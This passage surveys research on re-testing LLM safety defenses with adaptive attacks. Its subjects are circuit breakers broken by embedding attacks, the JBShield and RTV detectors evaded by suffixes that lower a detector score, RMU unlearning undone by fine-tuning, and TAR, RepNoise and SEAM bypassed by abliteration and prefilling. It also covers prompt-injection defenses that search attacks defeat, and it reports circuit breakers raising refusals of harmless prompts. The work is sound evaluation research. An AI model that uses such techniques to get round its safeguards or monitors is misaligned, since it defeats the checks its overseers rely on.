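The total is a weighted sum whose weights change over T training steps:

L = c_s · L_s + c_r · L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α · t/2T

At the first step (t = 0), all the weight is on the disruption loss. Halfway through, a quarter of the weight has moved to the loss that preserves ordinary behaviour, and by the end the two losses count equally. Zou and colleagues applied the disruption loss at the 10th and 20th layers and trained small add-on matrices instead of changing the original weights. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

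A model trained this way may start a harmful answer and then break off or produce nonsense. To check the mechanism, Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer and compared the two copies of Llama-3 layer by layer. The similarity between them began to change sharply at the 10th layer, before the model had generated any text of its own.

### Why the designers expected it to stop unseen attacks

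Zou and colleagues called circuit breakers "attack-agnostic" because the method, unlike adversarial training, does not have to cover the attacks. It only has to cover the harmful outputs, which they considered a well-defined set.

The argument holds only if every route to a harmful answer passes through the internal states that training disrupted. The loss does not guarantee this, because it acts only on the training texts and only at two layers. A different input might lead the model to the same answer through states that training did not disrupt.

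To test how far the effect spreads, the designers trained versions of a model on one category of harm each and attacked every version on all six categories. When the version was trained only on cybercrime, 4.4% of attacks seeking help with cybercrime succeeded, compared with 80.1% of attacks seeking misinformation. Versions trained on broader categories were better at resisting attacks in other categories. So circuit breakers may not need training examples of the attack, but they do need examples of something close to the harm.

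### The original evaluation

Zou and colleagues tested both models on HarmBench requests under ten conditions. HarmBench's LLM judge scored the answers, and the team checked the scores by hand. The table shows attack success rates for some of the conditions.

| Condition | Mistral, original | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3, original | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
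| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR (another language model keeps rewriting the request) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Input embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Circuit breakers barely reduced the models' general ability. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of ten, fell from 7.60 to 7.53. R2D2, the version of Mistral trained against GCG, scored only 6.00. GCG succeeded against R2D2 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than against Mistral with circuit breakers, but PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time.

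Circuit breakers also seemed to work outside plain text. In a model that accepts images, they cut the success rate of PGD, the standard gradient attack on images, from 91.0% to 14.3%. When Llama-3 could call software tools and the tester forced it to begin a call, circuit breakers cut compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%. A third language model, Cygnet, combined circuit breakers with related methods and averaged 0.8% across the ten conditions.

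An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, and against Mistral with circuit breakers that was PAIR, with a 23.3% success rate. Zou and colleagues tuned the defense's settings on static attacks and evaluated it with existing attacks that kept their usual objectives. The gradient attacks had access to the defended model's weights, but nobody had redesigned them to target circuit breakers.

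### The attacker who should always win

Before a model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone typing into a chatbot can produce only the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary. The input embedding attack assumes that the attacker has the weights and can feed in any numbers at all.

An attacker who can choose any input embeddings is like an image attacker who can replace the whole picture, and should always succeed, so the reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% were suspiciously low. Zou and colleagues' table also showed a weaker attack beating a stronger one, another familiar warning sign. The embedding attack should do at least as well as PAIR, because it can use the embeddings of any prompt PAIR might write, but on Mistral it succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 23.3% for PAIR.

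The rule is a little less certain for language models than for images. An attacker can always replace a picture of a panda with one of a real gibbon, but if training had truly removed a model's ability to write harmful text, no input would bring it back. The designers described their method in roughly these terms, as removing the ability to produce harmful outputs. The low figures could therefore have meant either a remarkable defense or a weak attack, and someone had to try a better attack to find out.

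Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler re-evaluated circuit breakers in July 2024. Schwinn had co-written the paper that Zou and colleagues cite for the embedding attack. He and Geisler thought the reported robustness contradicted earlier findings about attacks without limits. They changed the optimizer, the starting point of the search and the number of outputs they sampled from the model. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, report that these three changes were enough to reach a 100% success rate on both released models.

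None of the changes required special insight into circuit breakers. The first two help the search find weaknesses that already existed, as extra steps and restarts had done for attacks on image classifiers. Sampling more outputs matters because a single harmless answer doesn't show that the next one will be harmless. More samples also give an LLM judge more chances to err, so it was important that Schwinn and Geisler checked the judge by hand.

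They also acknowledged that their threat model fits open-weight models. Users of a company's chatbot can't feed embeddings directly into the model, and Zou and colleagues had themselves called the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model". But Zou and colleagues had also presented it as a stand-in for worst-case attackers, and resistance to it would have been their strongest evidence. Once the attack succeeded every time, the remaining evidence for circuit breakers came from weaker attacks.

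In the version published in the proceedings of the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Zou and colleagues again give 15.7% and 9.6% for the embedding attack and repeat their remark that the attack's threat model is unrealistic.

### What protection remained

The other rows of the table are compatible with the 100% result. For attackers limited to text, the designers measured success rates between 0% and 7.5% on Llama-3 with circuit breakers, compared with 3.7% to 44.5% on the original. On Mistral, circuit breakers lowered the range from 34.1–93.4% to 0–23.3%. These reductions are large, and someone who copies a known jailbreak from a website would probably notice the difference. But the measured rates are lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve, and in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues also reported a 100% success rate against circuit breakers.

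*Breaking Circuit Breakers* (mikes, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some idea of what the original evaluation had missed. It described three quick outside experiments, published a few days after the code and models came out. In one, the team aimed a standard attack at a different opening for the harmful answer and found the model moderately vulnerable. In another, they guided the attack by the model's internal activations and found it highly vulnerable.

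*Breaking Circuit Breakers* attributes the gap to the original evaluation's attacks, arguing that they all pushed the model to begin its response in a particular way. That is an overstatement, because PAIR rewrites requests and another attack translated them into other languages. But it is a fair description of GCG and the embedding attack, which were among the main tests of white-box robustness.

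The remaining experiment measured how often the model refused harmless prompts. With circuit breakers, the refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5% on a benchmark called or-bench-80k. Zou and colleagues had measured a smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3, on 500 harmless requests taken from real conversations. Both results may be right for the prompts tested, so a developer considering circuit breakers would have to measure refusals on the kinds of request their own users make.

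The claim was also limited in scope, since Zou and colleagues say in their conclusion that they focused on single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and the model answers it. Chatbot users can split a harmful request across several messages, as Rando and colleagues describe. A test over several turns therefore goes beyond what the designers claimed, although most users would assume that the defense covers such conversations.

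### JBShield

A defense can read a model's internal states, instead of changing them, and stop the model when they look suspicious. To compare this approach with circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognize harmful representations. The better type of probe cut the average success rate of five attacks on Llama-3 from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers, with the same share of harmless requests refused. Zou and colleagues noted that this was an easier test for the probes because none of the attackers knew a probe was there.

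JBShield, which Shenyi Zhang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, is a detector of this kind. It compares a prompt's representation with two directions that Zhang and colleagues calculated from example prompts. One, the toxic direction, separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The other separates jailbreaks from the plain harmful requests they disguise. JBShield calculates a cosine score for each and flags a prompt x only if both are high:

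flag x if s_toxic(x) ≥ T_toxic and s_jailbreak(x) ≥ T_jailbreak

When it detects the signals, it can also shift the model's states to strengthen the toxic signal and weaken the jailbreak signal, which should make a refusal more likely.

Zhang and colleagues reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, and they had tried an adaptive attack. According to Derya and Sunar, however, the JBShield paper does not describe that attack's objective in detail, and no code for it was public. Derya and Sunar designed their own adaptive attack and tried it on 100 HarmBench requests. They assumed an attacker who has full access to the model and the detector but can only add text to the end of a request.

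An attack that only suppressed the model's tendency to refuse succeeded on at most 6.1% of prompts, because JBShield flagged nearly all of them. The attack that worked also lowered the toxic score. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold every time, but JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so lowering one was enough. In its best setting, this attack succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector and 30.7% against the full system. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples did not help, and the attack still succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time against the detector.

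Derya and Sunar calculate these percentages only from the prompts for which the search produced a candidate. The best setting of the combined attack produced 88 candidates, and an earlier attack on the toxic score alone produced 94. Each succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests, although Derya and Sunar present the combined attack as stronger. Their main finding stands, since either result refutes the 0% figure.

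### A rebuilt detector and its adaptive test

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average representations of harmful and harmless prompts. RTV measures how closely a prompt's representation aligns with that direction at three layers and for each of the last five tokens. The resulting 15 numbers form a "fingerprint" f. RTV then calculates how unusual the fingerprint is:

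d(x) = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

Here μ is the average fingerprint of a group of known prompts and Σ describes how their fingerprints vary. For a single number, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average were 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.05, a value of 0.35 would be at distance 3. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks. It measures how far a prompt is from harmless prompts and from plainly harmful ones, which the model should refuse anyway, and flags the prompt if it is far from both.

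RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield when its threshold was set to wrongly flag about 5% of legitimate prompts, and 133 when false alarms were limited to 1%. Both results are static, because the prompts were produced to attack JBShield, not RTV. RTV also caught every prompt from five of nine standard attacks, but only 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR, where JBShield had caught 97% and 77%.

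Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its fingerprint, calibration and threshold. The better of their two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests. It used an average of 514.5 search steps per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield, and closer to 90 times as many per success. They attribute the difficulty to a conflict between the attacker's two aims: suppressing refusal moves the model's state away from the refusal direction, while evading RTV requires keeping the alignment that harmless prompts have.

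The explanation is plausible, and RTV's developers were right to attack their own defense. But 7% is the best result of only two attacks, both run by the developers themselves. They stopped every search at 600 steps, and most searches reached that limit. They tried five settings for the balance between the attack's two aims, and the smallest worked best, so an even smaller one might have worked better. Both attacks also tried to make prompts look harmless, although RTV also accepts prompts that look plainly harmful.

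PAIR gives a further reason for caution. It needs no knowledge of the detector, and RTV missed 42% of its prompts. The 42% is not directly comparable with the 7%, because a missed prompt doesn't always produce a harmful answer, and because PAIR rewrites the whole request while Derya and Sunar's attacker could only add to it. Still, someone choosing a detector for a chatbot would have to worry about attackers who rewrite requests.

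Derya and Sunar acknowledge that RTV detects PAIR poorly and that they tested it only on Llama-3-8B. They also didn't test it against an attacker who can feed in arbitrary embeddings, the kind that had broken circuit breakers. Luke Bailey and colleagues had already used such attacks to get past detectors that apply the same distance measure to a model's raw representations. Derya and Sunar call it "an open question" whether RTV's narrower fingerprint would resist them.

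## Unlearning and tamper-resistance claims under attack, 2024 to 2026

Anyone who can feed arbitrary embeddings into a language model has its weights and can therefore keep training it. By 2024, several groups had undone refusal training in open-weight models with a few steps of fine-tuning, so refusals provide little assurance once a developer publishes a model's weights. Researchers tried to provide stronger protection through unlearning and tamper resistance. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds certain knowledge, which an attacker would then have to teach it again. Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to survive changes to the weights.

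### Removing knowledge and hiding it

Under the strictest definition, an unlearned model is indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the dangerous documents. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) call this the gold standard in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. It is hard to check directly because training the comparison model would cost about as much as training the original.

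Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal for a single fact. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the model's weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure removes the fact completely if and only if

I( U(θ), Y ) = 0

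Here I is the mutual information, the amount someone could learn about Y by examining the unlearned weights. The right answer is 1948. If the organization had begun in 1949 and every training document had given that date, the weights after unlearning should look the same, apart from random variation between training runs.

A model that only hides the fact fails this standard, even if it never gives the date when asked, because an attacker might still find an input or a small change to the weights that brings the date back. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removing knowledge if it is hard enough to reach. But they point out that testing whether knowledge is well hidden is as hard as testing jailbreak resistance, which evaluators have often overestimated.

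### RMU and the WMDP questions

In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known unlearning method for dangerous knowledge, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Like circuit breakers, it works on the model's internal representations and needs two sets of text, a forget set on the dangerous topic and a retain set on things the model should keep. It adjusts a few of the model's early layers to minimize

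L = mean over forget set of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean over retain set of ‖M(t) − M_ref(t)‖²

M(t) is the representation of a token t in the copy being trained, and M_ref(t) is its representation in the original model. The vector u is fixed noise, c sets its size and α weights the second term. The first term pushes the representations of dangerous text towards the noise, and the second keeps the representations of other text close to the original. A model trained this way tends to produce gibberish when asked about a forgotten topic. Łucki and colleagues found that the model reacts strongly to keywords, and that once the noise is triggered, it distorts every later token in the prompt.

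Li and colleagues published RMU together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and the rest on chemistry. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material but not the material itself. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Łucki and colleagues count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a model can't score badly just by refusing.

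The 25% expected from random guessing can be too low a baseline, though. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model with no relevant knowledge could therefore score well above 25% through good test-taking habits, and a rise from 30% to 45% after an attack might not reflect any recovered knowledge.

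### Ten examples

Łucki and colleagues attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. They also trained two more versions of Zephyr. One was trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), a general unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely. The other was trained to refuse questions on the same topics with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of safety training. The DPO version let them check whether unlearning gives more protection than ordinary refusal training.

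Their attackers had the model's weights, could read and alter its internal states, and could retrain it. Zephyr answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly before any of the three treatments, and the table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimized text placed before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
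| Deleting a small set of weights (0.9% to 2.4%) | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Removing one direction from the internal states at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten biology examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

RMU had cut accuracy by 34.5 percentage points, and fine-tuning on ten examples restored 31.7 of them:

(61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) ≈ 92%

The same calculation gives 80% for DPO and 66% for NPO. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered fully.

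The ten examples came from the retain set, which covers general biology and by definition does not overlap with the forgotten topics. Examples from the forget set might have taught the model some of the answers again. After fine-tuning, the RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly, and ten passages on other subjects can't contain 400 answers, so nearly all of that knowledge must already have been in the weights. An accuracy of 61.6% is also well above what a model could get by picking the longest answer. The evidence is a little weaker for NPO and DPO because their ten examples were multiple-choice questions, so some of their gain may come from the models answering such questions sensibly again.

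Ordinary safety training with DPO held up somewhat better than RMU against these attacks. Fine-tuning recovered a smaller share of the lost accuracy from the DPO model than from the RMU model, and the DPO model also had lower accuracy after each of the other three attacks. RMU did better only when Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers off the model's intermediate layers. They got 48.2% accuracy from the DPO model at its best layer and 31.8% from the RMU model. The designers of RMU had reported the same strength. NPO was the hardest of the three to reverse, but it also reduced general ability the most. It scored 52.1% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, against 58.1% for the original model and 57.1% for RMU.

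An earlier test had found GCG, the gradient-based prompt attack, ineffective against RMU, and the attack that used optimized text shows why. Łucki and colleagues note that noise in a model's internal states easily disrupts standard versions of GCG, and RMU adds such noise. This looks a lot like gradient masking. Łucki and colleagues changed the attack to search for text that stops the noise from starting, and tuned it on six questions. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9%. An attacker needs the weights to find such text, but not to use it.

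Some rows in the table don't describe a realistic threat. The attack that removed a direction from the internal states reached 64.7% by using the original Zephyr, but an attacker who has that model has no reason to repair the unlearned one. Without the original, the attack reached 52.5% to 54.6%. High multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't guarantee useful help. With the best optimized text, the RMU model could pick the right options but often still couldn't hold a coherent conversation. These results are strong evidence about what the weights contain, but weaker evidence about what a criminal could do with them.

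RMU's designers had also claimed less than the word "unlearning" suggests. They assumed attackers without access to the weights, and they reported that fine-tuning on the whole forget set brought the knowledge back. Łucki and colleagues showed that RMU does not remove knowledge the way unlearning is supposed to, which matters to anyone who would publish a model's weights relying on RMU. They did not refute a claim that RMU survives fine-tuning, because its designers had not made one.

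### Testing on facts the attacker never saw

Researchers had often tested unlearning by retraining a model on the forgotten facts and counting the steps needed to recover them. Deeb and Roger object that there is no good baseline for this count. If the facts return after 50 steps, it is unclear whether the model had hidden them or simply learned them quickly.

They avoid the problem by splitting the facts. The developer unlearns a set of independent facts, meaning that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. The tester then divides the set at random into T and V, retrains the model on T and measures its accuracy on V. Retraining on T can't teach the model V, so any accuracy on V above guessing comes from knowledge that survived unlearning. A good unlearning method U is one that keeps this accuracy low even under the best attack:

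minimize over U: max over attacks of E[ accuracy on V after an attack that uses T ]

Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using facts the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157, in multiple-choice form. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case.

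That figure is a recovery rate, the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. It is easy to misread because a model that had lost everything would still score about 25% by guessing. If, to use invented numbers, the original scores 75% and the unlearned model 66%, the recovery rate is 88%, but a model that was only guessing would have a rate of 33%. Measured from the guessing level, the unlearned model has regained (66 − 25) / (75 − 25), or 82%, of what it could have lost, so the finding still holds.

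Unlearning failed even when it was allowed to damage the model's other abilities. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining on T still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

Deeb and Roger got quite different results for facts they had taught the model themselves. They invented names and birthdays, fine-tuned the model on them, and then unlearned them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the model got fewer than 35% of the held-out birthdays right after retraining. A model that had never been taught the birthdays got up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods came close to real removal. With RMU, the recovery rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned through fine-tuning are easier to erase because they are stored more superficially than facts from the original training.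 They tested only one dataset of this kind. Still, some unlearning benchmarks use invented facts for convenience, and a method that does well on them may not work on knowledge the model absorbed from millions of web pages.

They also checked whether their test would catch hidden knowledge that they knew was there. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, reaching 98% accuracy. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the knowledge in the first half intact. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 83%.

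A high recovery rate shows that a method hid the knowledge, but a low one doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some would not recover the others. The test also works only for separate facts, and an ability such as writing code is hard to split into independent halves.

### Training a safeguard to survive fine-tuning

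If attackers can undo unlearning by fine-tuning, a developer might train the model in advance to resist fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed such a method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They considered attackers who have the weights and can fine-tune them within a reasonable budget, such as 500 steps, but can't spend a large fraction of what it cost to train the model. They excluded prompt-based attacks.

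TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard, such as unlearning. The trainer then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on dangerous text, measures how dangerous the result is, and adjusts the original weights to make it less so:

minimize over θ: λ₁ · E[ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe, L_retain is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the two. This is adversarial training in which the attacker changes the network instead of the input images. Calculating exactly how the outcome of many fine-tuning steps depends on the starting weights would take too much computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues approximate it by treating the attack as if it added a fixed change to the weights.

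The choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, mattered a good deal. A model trained simply to raise the attacker's training loss learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. A test that stopped early would have made the defense look excellent. A loss that spreads the model's predictions evenly over possible next tokens worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

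In one version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps in tests with up to 26 attackers, many of which were not used in its training. They added some of the attackers after finding that these broke earlier versions of the method, as Carlini and colleagues advise. But they summarize resistance as an average over the attackers, which hides how well the strongest one did.

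Qi, Wei and colleagues, including Carlini, re-examined TAR and a related defense, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first released in December 2024). By then the claim for TAR had grown to 5,000 steps and 28 attackers. The researchers kept to the threat models the defenses' designers had set and, at the request of TAR's designers, used the latest version of the model by default.

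The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples at random. They ran the attack five times, and at two of the learning rates in the original evaluation, the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as an undefended model after fine-tuning. Without shuffling, they reproduced the published figures. The original result was accurate for one ordering of the examples, but an attacker could try others.

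TAR also failed under some random seeds when Qi and colleagues reran three of its designers' attacks with the designers' code. Someone who has downloaded a model can try as many seeds as their computing budget allows, and no one can revoke their access.

Other small changes weakened the defenses, including a different implementation of the same fine-tuning procedure, slightly different settings, and a different layout for the test questions. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's own paper had already shown it to be vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which uses little compute because it trains a small add-on rather than the whole network. They also recovered knowledge from a RepNoise model by trying many training settings.

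Qi and colleagues allow that TAR and RepNoise may still make attacks harder in some cases, and suggest that designers make narrower claims and test them rigorously. They offer the rating system for safes as a model. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, whereas "tamper-resistant" alone doesn't specify the attacker's skill, tools or time.

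### Attacks that skip the fine-tuning

All of these tests assumed that the attacker would fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker would need to. They studied TAR and SEAM, a newer safeguard designed by Wang and colleagues. SEAM arranges the weights so that each fine-tuning step towards harmful text also reduces the model's general competence, which leaves the attacker with a ruined model.

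Kuo and colleagues used two well-known attacks that involve no training. In abliteration, the attacker finds the direction in the model's internal states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and deletes it from the weights. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. They tested both attacks on models of one to eight billion parameters, using three sets of harmful requests. In their summary, attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table shows the effect of abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

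| Requests | Ordinary refusal training | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM did very little to stop the attack. TAR did better, but its figures are inconsistent. It complied with 29% of HarmBench requests before the attack, which does not fit the "below 10%" in the summary. Kuo and colleagues also give two different results for the full attack on TAR. Another of their tables puts it at 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench.

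Kuo and colleagues count successes in a way that favours the attacker. They tried 96 versions of abliteration on each request and counted the request as broken if any version worked. An LLM judge decided each case, so it had 96 chances per request to record a success by mistake. This can't explain the result for SEAM, though. When they used only ten versions, chosen in advance on separate requests, success rates against SEAM were 70%, 96% and 93% on the three sets.

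TAR's designers could fairly object that Kuo and colleagues, who trained TAR and SEAM into the models themselves, used them to protect refusals. TAR's designers had concentrated on restricting dangerous knowledge and, according to Qi and colleagues, reported only marginal success with refusals. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well TAR protects unlearning. For refusals, Kuo and colleagues convincingly explain that the model still has the harmful knowledge from its original training, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal. They report that their own defense, which includes abliteration in the training, cuts attack success rates by 10% to 20%, which would still leave most of the attacks on SEAM working.

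Abliteration and prefilling were both well known when TAR and SEAM appeared, yet Kuo and colleagues write that nobody had systematically tested these safeguards against them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly argues that research on tamper resistance has focused mainly on harmful fine-tuning, although someone who runs a model on their own computer can manipulate its prompts or internal states much more easily. As of 2026, then, adaptive testing is not routine for safeguards on open-weight models. It is less clear whether the designers of the newest unlearning methods do better, because these two evaluations concentrate on safeguards against harmful requests. Readers can check whether those designers follow Deeb and Roger's 2024 advice, which is to state whether a method is meant to remove knowledge or make it harder to reach, to test any claim of removal with attacks like Deeb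 and Roger's, and to release the model. A lower WMDP score alone does not show that a method has removed the knowledge.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also leave certain documents out of the training data. Deeb and Roger dismissed this as impractical because the datasets are so large. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues did it at modest scale, and their models resisted fine-tuning far better than any of the safeguards above.

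The filtering had two stages. A list of technical terms flagged any document that contained at least two of them, and a small classifier then decided which flagged documents to remove. Because the classifier ran only on flagged documents, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the data. The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and found that filtering did not reduce ability on general tests.

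O'Brien and colleagues expected models' habit of picking the longest answer to distort their results. They had trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on the WMDP biology questions, barely better than it would get by always picking the longest answer. So they built two stricter tests. One kept the 868 questions that other language models couldn't answer from the options alone. The other had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

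In their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on biology papers close to the forbidden topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models scored well below the unfiltered one throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly disabled the circuit breakers they had added to an unfiltered model for comparison, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

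This second result also supports Łucki and colleagues. They found that models treated with RMU regained the missing answers after unrelated training, and inferred that RMU had never removed the knowledge. That inference would be weaker if unrelated training also raised the scores of models that had never had the knowledge, but in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment it did not.

Filtering also failed when the question came with a passage containing the answer, because the models could still use information in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with a supplied passage defeated every model O'Brien and colleagues tested. They note that an attacker who can find the passage may not need the model. An attack on the models' internal states also worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, but it did not work when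 the model had to rate each answer separately. They therefore suspect that it taught the models better test-taking habits rather than biology.

They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little money. They think the real obstacle may be getting good training material. Li and colleagues reportedly spent over $200,000 making the WMDP questions and datasets, and instructions for real weapons should be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much harder, or how much of that material an attacker would need.

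Filtering training data also suits some kinds of harm better than others. A model can't pick up a specific laboratory technique from documents that don't mention it, but it can probably learn to be abusive, or to go along with a harmful request, from almost any large collection of text. Other researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. Filtering has to happen before training, so it does nothing for models that people have already downloaded.

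The same team designed the filter and ran the attacks, and they say other kinds of tampering would probably recover more of the filtered knowledge than theirs did. They released the models, so outsiders can run their own attacks. The models are small, can't follow instructions the way a chatbot does, and know less than other open models of similar size. A larger model might infer some of the missing biology from what remained in its training data.

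## Twelve defenses retested and the turn to measuring cost, 2025 to 2026

Most people use a language model through a company's website or app, where an attacker can't access the weights and can only choose what the model reads. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses, nearly all meant for this situation. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

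Two of the twelve defenses were tested against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in data the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user. Injection matters most for models that can send mail or change files, because the attacker can then direct those actions.

### Four kinds of defense and four kinds of attacker

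Prompting defenses add instructions to the model's input, for instance by marking the trusted text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted data. Training defenses fine-tune the model to resist attacks. Nasr and colleagues put circuit breakers in this group, although that method trains on harmful answers rather than attacks. Filters are separate, smaller models that check the input or output and block whatever looks dangerous.

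The remaining defenses depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming data, and treats the data as hostile if the detector fails to repeat the word. MELON runs the main model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model tries the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the data.

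All four kinds of attacker repeatedly propose attacks, score the results and use the best attempts to write the next ones. The gradient attacker uses the model's gradients to choose its next attempt. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model, and training adjusts its weights to favor attempts that work. The search attacker is a language model that keeps rewriting the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people who entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

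Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to beat each defense. The table gives the results of the automated attacks. The results for the search attack are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defense | Approach | Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Search | 95% |
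| RPO | Prompting | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
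| MELON | Secret knowledge | Search | 89% |

The defenses faced different tests, so the rows aren't a ranking. The StruQ attacker only had to make the model produce a particular word, which is much easier than getting it to send an email.

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a test environment in which a model carries out office tasks while reading data that contains injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues got 5% when they ran AgentDojo's standard attack themselves, so the original figure was about right for what it measured. The limits of the standard attack are clearer on GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, where it never worked but the search attack worked 75% of the time. A test using only the standard attack would therefore have given a near-perfect score to any filter placed in front of GPT-5 Mini, including one that did nothing.

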